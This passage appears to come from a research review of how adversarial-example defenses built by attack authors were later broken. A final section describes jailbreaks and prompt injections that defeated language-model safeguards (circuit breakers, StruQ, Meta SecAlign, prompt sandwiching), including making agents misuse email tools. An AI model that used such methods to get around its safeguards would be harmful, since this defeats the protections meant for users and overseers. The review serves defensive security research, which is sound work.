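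Tramèr's team also gave a theorem about attackers the network hadn't met in training. Informally, if the network resists examples from the frozen networks, its error on a future black-box attacker's examples is bounded too, as long as that attacker isn't much stronger on average. The formal version comes from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how well a model does on data that differ from its training data. With probability at least $1-p$,

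$$R(h, A^*) \leq \hat{R}(h, A_{\text{train}}) + \text{disc}(A_{\text{train}}, A^*) + 2R_N + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}\right)$$

The left side is the expected loss of the network $h$ on the future attacker's examples, and $\hat{R}$ is its average loss on the $N$ training examples. $R_N$ measures how flexible the family of networks is. Both $R_N$ and the last term shrink toward zero as $N$ grows.

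The discrepancy, $\text{disc}$, does not shrink with more data. It is the most that the rate of agreement between any two networks in the family can differ between the training attackers' examples and the future attacker's. It stays small if the attacks that are hard for a network now are good predictors of which attacks will be hard for it later. Nobody can compute it for an attack that doesn't exist yet, so the theorem precisely states the assumption that future attacks will resemble the training attacks in this way, but gives no reason to believe it.

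### Black-box results on ImageNet

The team tested the networks with adversarial examples made on three other networks not used in training. They ran five attacks, some single-step and some iterative, on each of the three and on all three together, for a total of 20. The table gives error rates at a budget of 16 levels, with the worst of the 20 in the last column.

| Network and training | No attack | White-box single step | Worst transferred attack |
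|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two frozen sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three frozen sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two frozen sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

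Ensemble adversarial training clearly helped against transferred examples. Under the worst attack, the best network's error rate was 7.4 points above its undefended counterpart's error rate with no attack. Adding a third frozen source model made little difference to the Inception v3 network, which suggests that separating the attack from the network being trained mattered more than variety among the sources.

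With three frozen sources, however, the network's error rate under a white-box single-step attack rose from 26.6% to 43.3%. Only a quarter of the adversarial examples in training came from the network's own gradients, which explains part of the increase. But those gradients had also become more useful to an attacker. A single step reached 18% of the loss that an iterative attack found, up from 7% and close to the undefended network's 19%.

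The MNIST results were more mixed than the team's summary of them. For one of the four small architectures, training with three frozen source models cut the worst error under transferred attacks from 29.3% to 14.5%. For a fully connected network, adding one frozen source model raised that error from 32.5% to 38.6%, and using three lowered it only to 29.8%.

In the ImageNet tests, FGSM was the strongest of the transferred attacks. Iterative attacks transferred poorly, and attacking the three outside networks together was no more effective. The low error rates therefore depended on iterative attacks continuing to transfer poorly, a limitation that was hard to see in 2017.

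### The NIPS 2017 competition

Other people soon attacked the defense under fixed rules. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organized for NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference. Some teams submitted programs that produce adversarial images, and others submitted classifiers. The organizers ran every attack on a set of ImageNet-like photographs, then ran every classifier on all the results. For each batch, they randomly limited changes to each pixel value to 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels. The attack programs could not query the classifiers. A classifier's score was its average accuracy over all attacks.

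Tramèr's team entered their Inception ResNet v2 as a baseline. In the first development round, in August 2017, it finished first among 70 submissions with a score of 95.3%, ahead of the runner-up's 89.9%. The organizers had chosen easy photographs, and the network classified 97.9% of them correctly without an attack, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by only 2.6 points on average.

The team then released the network publicly, and in the final round it finished 56th with a score of 77.3%. Its accuracy against the most damaging attack was 1.9%. The final round was no longer a black-box test of the network, because anyone could compute its gradients. The winning attack did this with an ensemble of eight networks that included all three of Tramèr's. The fall from first place is therefore weak evidence about the original black-box claim.

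Most of the final defenses built on the released network. The runner-up randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to the network and scored 92.4%. Another team randomly perturbed images before using the same network and had the best worst-case accuracy in the competition, 53.6%. The winner used a denoising method and averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against the most effective attack on it. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that even a classifier with high average accuracy remains vulnerable to an attacker who can find the right examples.

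When scores are averaged over many attacks, a defense also gains from resisting weak ones, although a real attacker would choose the strongest. The attack programs could not respond to the final defenses, so the competition could not test how well the random perturbations would work against an attacker who knew about them.

### White-box attacks

Tramèr's team acknowledged that their ensemble-trained networks do not withstand iterative white-box attacks or their own random-step attack, with error rates similar to those of the single-step network. For Inception v3, that means an error rate of about 65% under the random-step attack. For iterative attacks, they referred readers to Kurakin's results, where accuracy had dropped to 1.5%.

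Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) later found similar results in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, when they repeated the competition's procedure with the eight-network ensemble. A plain iterative attack fooled the released Inception ResNet v2 on 96.4% of the images. The attack had to fool seven other networks at the same time, so an attack on this network alone might have done better.

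These results fall within a limit the paper itself stated, which is why Athalye and colleagues left it out of their study. Tramèr's team also stated a limit in the black-box setting. An attacker who can query the network and see its probabilities can estimate its gradient from small changes to the input, then run the random-step attack. The team's black-box claim was mainly about attackers who cannot query the network and must transfer examples from a network of their own.

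Kurakin and colleagues went a little further in their report on the competition, writing that training on examples from several networks can "largely" overcome adversarial training's tendency to learn gradient masking. The improved loss ratios support that claim. But a network can have informative gradients and still be easy to fool, as undefended networks are.

### What 2020 work showed about the random first step

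Tramèr's team had abandoned training on their randomized attack after the poor result on MNIST. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that a small change to the random step made single-step training work against iterative attacks. The method starts from a point drawn uniformly from the whole budget, takes one gradient step and clips the result back into the budget. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels, the network kept 46.1% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, compared with 0% when trained without the random start. Seven-step PGD training with the same speedups reached 50.7% but took more than five times as long.

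They compared their version directly with Tramèr's on MNIST, training each ten times with a budget of 0.3:

| Random start | Gradient step | Accuracy under PGD (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moved by exactly 0.15 (Tramèr) | 0.15 | 34.6% ± 36.1 |
| Every pixel moved by exactly 0.15 | 0.30 | 26.5% ± 32.5 |
| Uniform within 0.30 | 0.15 | 72.9% ± 10.4 |
| Uniform within 0.30 | 0.30 | 86.2% ± 0.8 |

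The uniform start made the largest difference. The huge spread in the first row means Tramèr's version sometimes worked fairly well and sometimes failed, so the 18.0% his team measured may have been partly bad luck.

Wong and colleagues also computed the exact robust accuracy of small MNIST networks. At a budget of 0.1, it was 96.8% with single-step training and 96.7% with PGD training, so at least at that budget, the robustness was not an artifact of a weak attack.

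The usual failure in single-step training is called "catastrophic overfitting". A network may gain real robustness for a while, then lose all of it within an epoch or two (one epoch is one pass through the training data). *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. This looks very much like Tramèr's degenerate minimum.

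The two papers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong's team thought it exposed the network to more varied examples. In Tramèr's version, each pixel ends up either unchanged or at the full budget, so the network never sees anything in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training but pushing every pixel of the result to the edge of the budget. The network did just as well, with 50.6% compared with 50.5%, so variety can't be essential. They argued that a random start mainly makes the average perturbation smaller, and that a straight-line approximation of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8 levels to 7 gave 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. (For both figures they stopped training before any collapse.)

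This explanation is convincing for CIFAR-10 but doesn't obviously account for Tramèr's version. If the gradient is unrelated to the random signs, about half the pixels return to their original values, and the perturbation's $L_2$ length is about 71% of the maximum. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's formula gives about 82% for a uniform start followed by a full step. Tramèr's version should then have been safer, but it did much worse in the MNIST runs.

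The random start also stops working at larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it extended the range of single-step training on CIFAR-10 from 6 levels to 9, and that accuracy under PGD was 0% at 10. They proposed a remedy, GradAlign, that adds a term to the training loss to keep the gradient at the image aligned with the gradient at random points $\eta$ inside the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x, y, \eta}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(x, y),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta, y)\right)\right]$$

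A high value rules out the kind of bump in the loss surface that misleads a single-step attack. With this term, single-step training came close to ten-step PGD training even at large perturbation budgets.

Starting from a uniformly random point might have made the 2017 MNIST experiment succeed, but it probably wouldn't have been enough on ImageNet. Wong's ImageNet networks had perturbation budgets of 2 and 4 pixel levels, compared with 16 in Tramèr's experiments.

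### Stronger transfer attacks

The black-box claim depended on how well attackers could transfer examples, and they soon got better at it. An iterative attack follows one network's gradient so closely that it exploits quirks other networks don't share. The winning attack in the 2017 competition reduced this problem with momentum, which means that each step follows a running total of past gradients as well as the current one. Xie and colleagues added random changes to the image. Before computing each gradient, their attack enlarges the image by a random amount and pads it with zeros, with probability $p$, so that the perturbation has to work at many sizes and positions. Writing $T$ for this random change, the combined attack is

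$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(T(x_t; p), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(T(x_t; p), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

The factor $\mu$ sets how much past gradients count, and Xie's team used $\mu = 1$ and $p = 0.5$.

They took seven ImageNet networks, four undefended and three from Tramèr's team, made adversarial examples on six at a time and tested them on the seventh. The perturbation budget was 15 levels, and all seven networks classified the 5,000 original images correctly. The table shows how often each attack fooled the network left out.

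| Network left out | Plain iterative | With momentum | With momentum and random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, two frozen sources | 12.9% | 22.8% | 44.6% |
| Inception v3, three frozen sources | 15.1% | 26.1% | 44.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two frozen sources | 8.8% | 15.8% | 39.4% |
| Four undefended networks | 25.4–43.7% | 55.6–71.4% | 70.9–80.7% |

With almost the same perturbation budget, the most successful transferred attack in the 2017 paper fooled Tramèr's three networks on about 9% to 14% of the images they classified correctly without an attack. By this rough comparison, the new attack was three to five times as successful.

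When Xie's team left out one ensemble-trained network, the six networks they attacked still included the other two. This helps the attacker but stays within the original threat model, in which a black-box attacker knows the training procedure and can train similar networks. The attack was weaker without any defended network to work from. Examples made on a single undefended network fooled the three ensemble-trained ones at most 35.2%, 29.4% and 19.0% of the time.

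This counts as erosion under the report's definitions, because measured robustness fell a long way but the ensemble-trained networks still resisted the new attack much better than undefended ones.

A year later, attackers no longer needed defended networks to craft their examples. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) introduced an attack that optimizes the perturbation over many slightly shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, so the attack approximates the result by blurring one gradient with a fixed convolution kernel. The perturbation then depends less on exactly which regions of the image matter most to the networks used to craft it. Combined with random resizing, and using only four normally trained networks as sources, the attack fooled eight defenses, including Tramèr's three networks,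 82% of the time on average.

That comes close to refuting the original abstract's claim of "strong robustness to black-box attacks". The theorem still holds because it applies only to future attackers who are not much stronger than those in training, and the attackers who appeared within two years were much stronger.

Tramèr's team later added a note to the end of the paper's abstract, acknowledging that researchers had since found more sophisticated black-box attacks that transfer much better and lower the networks' accuracy.

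## How did later defenses by attack authors fare?

Three defenses are too few to show a pattern, and attack authors kept proposing new ones. In each case below, at least one of the defense's authors had already published a recognized attack that makes a model give wrong or forbidden outputs. These cases are well known rather than randomly sampled, and a broken defense tends to attract more attention than one nobody has tried hard to break, so the share of failures here is weak evidence of how attack authors' defenses fare in general.

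| Defense | Attack authors | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier-class detector, February 2017 | Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel, Kathrin Grosse | Saliency-map attack, 2015; a version for Android malware, 2016 |
| Feature squeezing, April 2017 | Weilin Xu, David Evans, Yanjun Qi | Automatic evasion of PDF malware detectors, 2016 |
| Adversarial logit pairing, March 2018 | Ian Goodfellow, Alexey Kurakin | Fast gradient sign method, 2014; basic iterative method, 2016 |
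| Three defenses, 2019 | Tianyu Pang, Jun Zhu | Momentum attack, 2017 |
| Ensemble everything everywhere, August 2024 | Stanislav Fort | One perturbation that changes the labels of many images, 2023 |
| StruQ and SecAlign, 2024 | David Wagner | Carlini and Wagner's attacks, 2016 |
| Circuit breakers, June 2024 | Andy Zou, Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson | A widely used automated attack on language models, 2023 |

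Fort is the weakest fit, since that attack is far less well known than most of the others.

### A class for adversarial examples

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. They reasoned that a network would classify adversarial examples correctly if these followed the same distribution as its training data. They concluded that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution, which a statistical test should be able to detect. This argument shows that some difference exists, but not that a defender can find it in a limited number of samples or that it stays the same when the attacker changes methods.

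Grosse's team built two tools. The first was a statistical test that compared a batch of suspicious inputs with ordinary data, and it usually needed about 50 adversarial examples to give a confident result. The second worked on single inputs. To build it, the team trained an ordinary network and crafted adversarial examples for it, then trained a new network with an extra "outlier" class on batches that were two-thirds ordinary inputs and one-third adversarial examples labeled as outliers.

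They tested the new network in the white-box setting, crafting adversarial examples against it with the fast gradient sign method and the saliency-map attack. On MNIST, the network flagged more than 99.7% of the fast gradient sign examples and 83.8% of the saliency-map examples. Its accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. They also tested the defense on Android malware and a medical dataset. Detection exceeded 80% on two of the three datasets, and on the third an attacker had to make changes 150% larger to succeed.

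This test was weak because its attacks, the fast gradient sign method and the saliency-map attack, had also supplied the outliers for training. It left out Carlini and Wagner's much stronger attack, which had been public for six months.

Three months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke this detector along with nine others. They didn't need a new attack, because a digit classifier with an outlier class is a classifier with eleven classes. The attacker can pick one of the ten digits as the target and run the usual optimization. This succeeded every time on MNIST, with an average $L_2$ change of 2.26, about 10% more than the 2.05 on the undefended network.

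When Carlini and Wagner trained the detector on examples from their own attack, it caught 98.5% of new ones made for the undefended network, but it failed when the attacker targeted the detector itself. Attackers didn't need its weights, because examples made on a similarly trained copy fooled it 98% of the time, the same rate as without the defense. The statistical test could not distinguish 100 of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial digits from ordinary ones, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images.

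Grosse and colleagues conceded the point in a footnote to their abstract, adding that optimization-based attacks take more computation. Papernot and McDaniel's redesigned distillation, posted the same month as the break, also has an outlier class but requires no adversarial examples for training.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, also proposed a detector. They argued that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker more ways to alter an image. The detector "squeezes" an image by removing some of this detail and checks whether the network's output changes. One squeezer rounds the colors to fewer levels, which removes small changes to many pixels. Another replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood, which removes large changes to a few pixels.

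With $F$ for the network's probabilities and $s$ for a squeezer, the detector computes

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_s \|F(x) - F(s(x))\|_1$$

Suppose a network gives an ordinary photograph probabilities of 0.66 for panda, 0.24 for gibbon and 0.10 for bus, and squeezing changes these to 0.60, 0.29 and 0.11. The photograph's score is the sum of the absolute differences, 0.12. For an adversarial version, squeezing might change probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, for a score of 1.30. The detector rejects images that score above a threshold. Xu's team set the threshold to reject about 5% of ordinary images, which made it 1.14 on CIFAR-10.

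They tested the detector on eleven attacks that were not designed to evade it. It caught 98% of the successful adversarial examples on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It did worst against the oldest attack, the fast gradient sign method, catching only 21% of its examples on CIFAR-10. Xu's team suspected that their squeezers were better at removing small perturbations than the larger ones this attack makes. A follow-up the next month, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), reported detection rates of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks then known.

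In June 2017, two months after the original paper, He, Wei and colleagues (2017), including Carlini, published an adaptive attack in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. Their optimizer followed the gradients of two copies of the network, one given the image itself and the other given the smoothed version. They left color rounding out of the gradient because it would have made the gradient zero, but they checked every candidate image against the full detector. The attack succeeded on every image they tried from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

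He and colleagues described the changes as still very small. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where the average $L_2$ change was 0.60, but generous for MNIST, where it was 4.76. In their detector paper, Carlini and Wagner had said people begin to notice changes of 3.81 on MNIST. Feature squeezing did make the attack harder, since the attacker had to make changes about three times as large as those needed against an undefended network on both datasets.

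Xu's team replied in the version of their paper they presented at a security conference in February 2018. They ran He's attack on their own MNIST network with a much stricter threshold, and the attack's success rate fell to 68%. They then clipped every pixel change to at most 0.3, the usual $L_\infty$ limit for MNIST, and the success rate dropped to 1%.

The 1% is weak evidence of robustness. The attack by He minimizes the $L_2$ distance, so it can change a few pixels a lot. The largest pixel change in its successful images averaged 0.79, and clipping such an image to the $L_\infty$ budget afterward can easily stop it from fooling the model. An attack that stayed within the $L_\infty$ budget throughout its search would have been a fairer test.

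Xu's team also tried randomizing the rounding threshold, which cut the attack's success rate from 68% to 17% when perturbation size was unlimited. They then tried to defeat their own defense by adapting the attack to target three thresholds at once. The success rate rose to 46.5%, although many of the resulting images were hard to recognize.

The final paper claims high detection rates only for attacks that ignore the defense, and says that robustness to adaptive attackers needs further study. He et al.'s result therefore mostly exposed an acknowledged limit. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) is stronger evidence against the claim itself, because it reports that existing attacks run at stronger settings get past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

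### Adversarial logit pairing

Goodfellow had the clearest opportunity to learn from an earlier break. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner posted their paper on thermometer encoding and eight other defenses in early February 2018. About six weeks later, Harini Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow posted *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, which cites that paper repeatedly.

They had taken several lessons from it. They built on the adversarial training of Mądry's team because Athalye's team had failed to break it. They tested their networks in the white-box setting with PGD, an attack that Athalye's team had endorsed. They also warned that they had no proof of robustness and that someone might develop attacks against their work.

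The new defense adds a term to adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training gives a network no sign that an altered cat photograph resembles the original more than it resembles any other cat. Kannan's team added this information by penalizing differences between the logits of each image $x_i$ and its adversarial version $\tilde{x}_i$:

$$J + \lambda\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \|Z(x_i) - Z(\tilde{x}_i)\|_2^2$$

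Here $J$ is the usual loss on the $m$ clean images and their adversarial versions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the panda photograph has logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 and its adversarial version has 1.5, 1.4 and 0.1, the squared differences sum to 0.41. With $\lambda = 0.5$, this pair contributes about 0.2 to the penalty before averaging.

The team trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, using 53 machines for about six days. Against white-box attacks with a budget of 16 levels out of 255, adversarial training alone gave an accuracy of 3.9%. Logit pairing raised it to 27.9%, while the best earlier defense had reached 1.5%. A ResNet-101 trained the same way reached 30.2%. Accuracy improved modestly on smaller images, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on the house numbers in SVHN.

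In the paper, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow also successfully attacked ensemble adversarial training, an earlier defense by two of them. They made adversarial examples on a network trained with logit pairing, which cut the black-box accuracy of an Inception v3 network with ensemble adversarial training from 66.6% to 47.1%. They suspected that the examples transferred so well because the source network had been trained on multi-step attacks.

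#### Ten steps

Kannan's team used eight attacks on ImageNet, but none took more than ten steps, and no step moved a pixel by more than 2 levels. A pixel that starts at its original value needs eight such steps to reach the edge of a 16-level budget, which leaves only two to correct a mistake. With PGD's random start, a pixel can start 10 levels below its original value and need 13 steps to reach the upper edge, more than any of these attacks took. Athalye's team had run attacks with at least ten times as many steps.

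A side experiment should have made the team more suspicious. For comparison, they paired the logits of two random clean images, which usually showed different things. Their explanation gives no reason for this to help, since it gives the network no information about adversarial examples. Yet it produced "high levels of robustness" on MNIST and SVHN. Simply penalizing large logits, which they called logit squeezing, gave 86.4% accuracy under attack on MNIST without adversarial training. They took these results as promising signs of defenses that needed little extra computation. The methods may instead have made the attack's search harder by changing the logits, as defensive distillation had.

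#### A thousand steps

In July 2018, four months after the paper appeared, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested an ImageNet network that Kannan's team had released. Using the team's own attack code, they significantly lowered the network's accuracy by raising the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. At the original perturbation budget, this attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.6%, and the network assigned 98.6% of the images to the attacker's chosen class.

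An undefended network also had about 0% accuracy at that budget. The only advantage they found for the defended network was that the attack took longer to converge. In their plots, the defended network's loss was sometimes bumpier and lower near the original image, which slows a gradient-based search. This resembles the masking that Tramèr's team had found in single-step adversarial training.

Engstrom and colleagues also criticized the training method. Mądry's version trains only on the worst perturbations the attack can find, whereas Kannan's also trains on clean images. Kannan's team also crafted their training examples to reach a chosen wrong class rather than to maximize the loss on the correct class. They used targeted attacks because Athalye's team had recommended them for evaluating ImageNet networks. Engstrom's team, which included Athalye, replied that the recommendation concerned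 attacks and did not extend to training a defense or showing that one is secure. Targeted attacks are easier to resist than untargeted ones, and under untargeted attacks the released network's accuracy was 0.1%.

Kannan's team acknowledged the result but said the figures in their paper came from other, unreleased networks. This limits what the break proves, because the released network was a residual network, not the Inception v3 that had scored 27.9%, and it was trained differently from the version the paper mainly recommends.

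#### What remained of the improvement

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) filled part of this gap in October with *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained networks with each of the proposed methods and searched for the step size and number of steps that did the most damage. They then restarted PGD from random points, up to 10,000 times on MNIST and 100 times on the other datasets. The table compares the default and strongest attack settings. "Half adversarial" means half of the training images were adversarial examples. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

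| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, default PGD | Accuracy, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | Half adversarial | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| MNIST | Half adversarial, with logit pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half adversarial | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half adversarial, with logit pairing | 21.8% | 10.5% |
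| Tiny ImageNet | Network released by Kannan's team | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half adversarial | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half adversarial, with logit pairing | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Logit squeezing seemed robust almost entirely because the attack settings were weak. Under default PGD, it looked better on CIFAR-10 than adversarial training, but the stronger attack, which used many restarts, reversed the order. So many restarts were necessary because, for some images, only a few starting points led to an adversarial example. Mosbach and colleagues found such cases when they plotted the loss from 10,000 starting points for individual digits.

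Adversarial logit pairing itself fared better. When half the training images were adversarial, adding it still improved accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 to 4.1 points. When all of them were adversarial, pairing improved accuracy under attack on Tiny ImageNet by only 0.2 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.2 points, and it slightly reduced robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Mosbach's team could not tell whether the gains were real or appeared only because a distorted loss still hindered their attack.

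The idea may therefore have some value, but nobody reproduced anything like the jump from 3.9% to 27.9% under a strong attack. For the released networks, the claim of state-of-the-art white-box robustness was wrong. Unlike thermometer encoding, this defense could be broken without a new attack technique, because Kannan's team had already used the right attack but stopped it too early.

### Defenses from the momentum attack's authors

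Pang and Zhu belonged to the team whose momentum attack won the 2017 competition. In 2019 they proposed three defenses with various co-authors. The first trains several networks to give different rankings of the wrong classes, so that an adversarial example for one network is less likely to fool the rest. The second replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with one that pulls the network's internal features toward a fixed point for each class. The third mixes the input with other images before classifying it. Tramèr, Carlini and two others broke all three in February 2020, along with ten other defenses.

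### Ensemble everything everywhere

In August 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense that seemed to achieve high robustness without adversarial training. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each and passes them through a network together. It then combines predictions from several layers of the network, not only the last one, using a rule called CrossMax.

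The rule keeps a single layer from deciding the outcome. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores. Each class's final score is its $k$-th highest across the layers. Suppose an attacker has fooled the last of three layers, which give panda and gibbon scores of (5, 3), (4, 3) and (1, 9). A simple average favors gibbon, 5.0 to 3.3. After the subtractions, the scores are (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−8, 0). With $k = 2$, panda's final score is 0 and gibbon's is −1, so panda wins.

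Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under standard perturbation budgets, using AutoAttack, a package of strong standard attacks that many researchers use to compare defenses. They also found that when they optimized a blank image toward a class such as "cat", the result had catlike features. Robust networks often behave this way, so this suggested that the defense's gradients were meaningful.

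In November, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that the gradients were masked anyway. Carlini and Tramèr were again on the team. They trained the defense with its official code and attacked 100 test images with a budget of 8 levels:

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
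| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average while crafting the adversarial examples. These examples fooled the complete defense more often than examples made by attacking it directly. This is probably because CrossMax's sorting step makes the output depend on only a few of the layers' scores, and a small change to the image can switch which ones.

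All the techniques in the table were several years old, and the planted-example test from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* had been public for two years. When Zhang's team applied that test, the original evaluation found the planted examples only 60% of the time. On the catlike images, Zhang's team pointed out that many robust networks have interpretable gradients, but such gradients don't guarantee robustness. An earlier defense, ME-Net, also had interpretable perturbations and low robustness.

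The first version of the attackers' report overstated the break because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. Fort found the bug, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version. Zhang's team now recommends saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program that uses no information about the attack.

The corrected result still refutes the claim for the released version of the defense. It doesn't cover the larger networks in the original paper, some of which combined the method with adversarial training, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release them. The first test of logit pairing had the same limitation.

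### Language models

Defenses for language models address two main problems. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its designers forbade, such as instructions for causing harm. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. Neither problem has a simple distance measure like $L_\infty$ to limit changes to the input, so an attacker may write almost anything.

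Several prominent attack authors have worked on these defenses. Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced a widely used automated attack on language models. A year later, they and others proposed circuit breakers, which train a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. Wagner, who had helped break both defensive distillation and thermometer encoding, co-wrote StruQ in February 2024. StruQ separates the user's instructions from the data the model reads and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data. SecAlign, which Wagner also co-wrote, trains a model to prefer the response to the real instruction over the response to an injected one. Meta SecAlign, from July 2025, applies this approach to a large open model.

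In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defenses with adaptive attacks, using several automated methods and a competition with more than 500 participants. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign were among the twelve, while the original SecAlign was not. An automated attack succeeded against circuit breakers on 100% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It succeeded against StruQ in every case the team tried. Meta SecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for a fixed set of attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks. The adaptive attack raised that rate to 96% three months after Meta SecAlign's release.

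These percentages measure different things. For StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model output a fixed phrase, while in AgentDojo the attacker had to make the model misuse tools such as email. Nasr and colleagues kept each defense's original type of test where they could and warned against comparing the figures. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so the results don't show how much the attacks would need in practice.

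The team saw a parallel with early adversarial training for images. All three defenses trained models on attacks prepared with known methods, and resistance to those attacks did not carry over to new ones. Tramèr, who helped write the 2025 paper, had found something similar in 2017 with single-step adversarial training.

On a selected set of tasks and defenses, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the competition's human participants together succeeded every time. This differs from the image cases, in which a few lines of code usually outperform any person working by hand.

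Two of the main contributors were retesting their own work. Chawin Sitawarin had co-written StruQ with Wagner. Sander Schulhoff had proposed prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Fixed attacks succeeded against prompt sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Participants in the competition, which Schulhoff helped organize, found another 178 ways to bypass it.

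## Did attack experience lead to stronger testing?

The table compares seven of the defenses by the attacks their authors could have used, the attacks they did use, and the size of the change a successful attack later needed.

| Defense | Attacks already public | Attacks its authors used | Adaptive attack? | Change a later attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation, 2015 | Optimization method of 2013, fast gradient sign method | Their own saliency-map attack; fast gradient sign method in 2016 | No | 36 pixels on MNIST, where the authors had allowed 112 |
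| Outlier-class detector, 2017 | Carlini and Wagner's attacks | Fast gradient sign method, saliency-map attack | No, but they ran both attacks on the finished detector | $L_2$ of 2.26 on MNIST, compared with 2.05 without the defense |
| Feature squeezing, 2017 | Carlini and Wagner's attacks | Eleven attacks on the undefended network | Only in the 2018 version | $L_2$ of 0.60 on CIFAR-10, about three times as much as without the defense |
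| Ensemble adversarial training, 2017 | Iterative attacks, Carlini and Wagner's attacks | White-box single-step attacks; single-step and iterative attacks transferred from other networks | Yes | 15 levels out of 255, where the authors had allowed 16 |
| Thermometer encoding, 2018 | PGD, transfer attacks | LS-PGA, a transfer attack | Yes | 0.031, the authors' own budget |
| Adversarial logit pairing, 2018 | PGD with 100 steps or more | PGD and similar attacks with at most ten steps | No | 16 levels out of 255, the authors' own budget |
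| Ensemble everything everywhere, 2024 | Transfer from a simplified copy, averaging gradients over random noise | AutoAttack | No | 8 levels out of 255, the authors' own budget |

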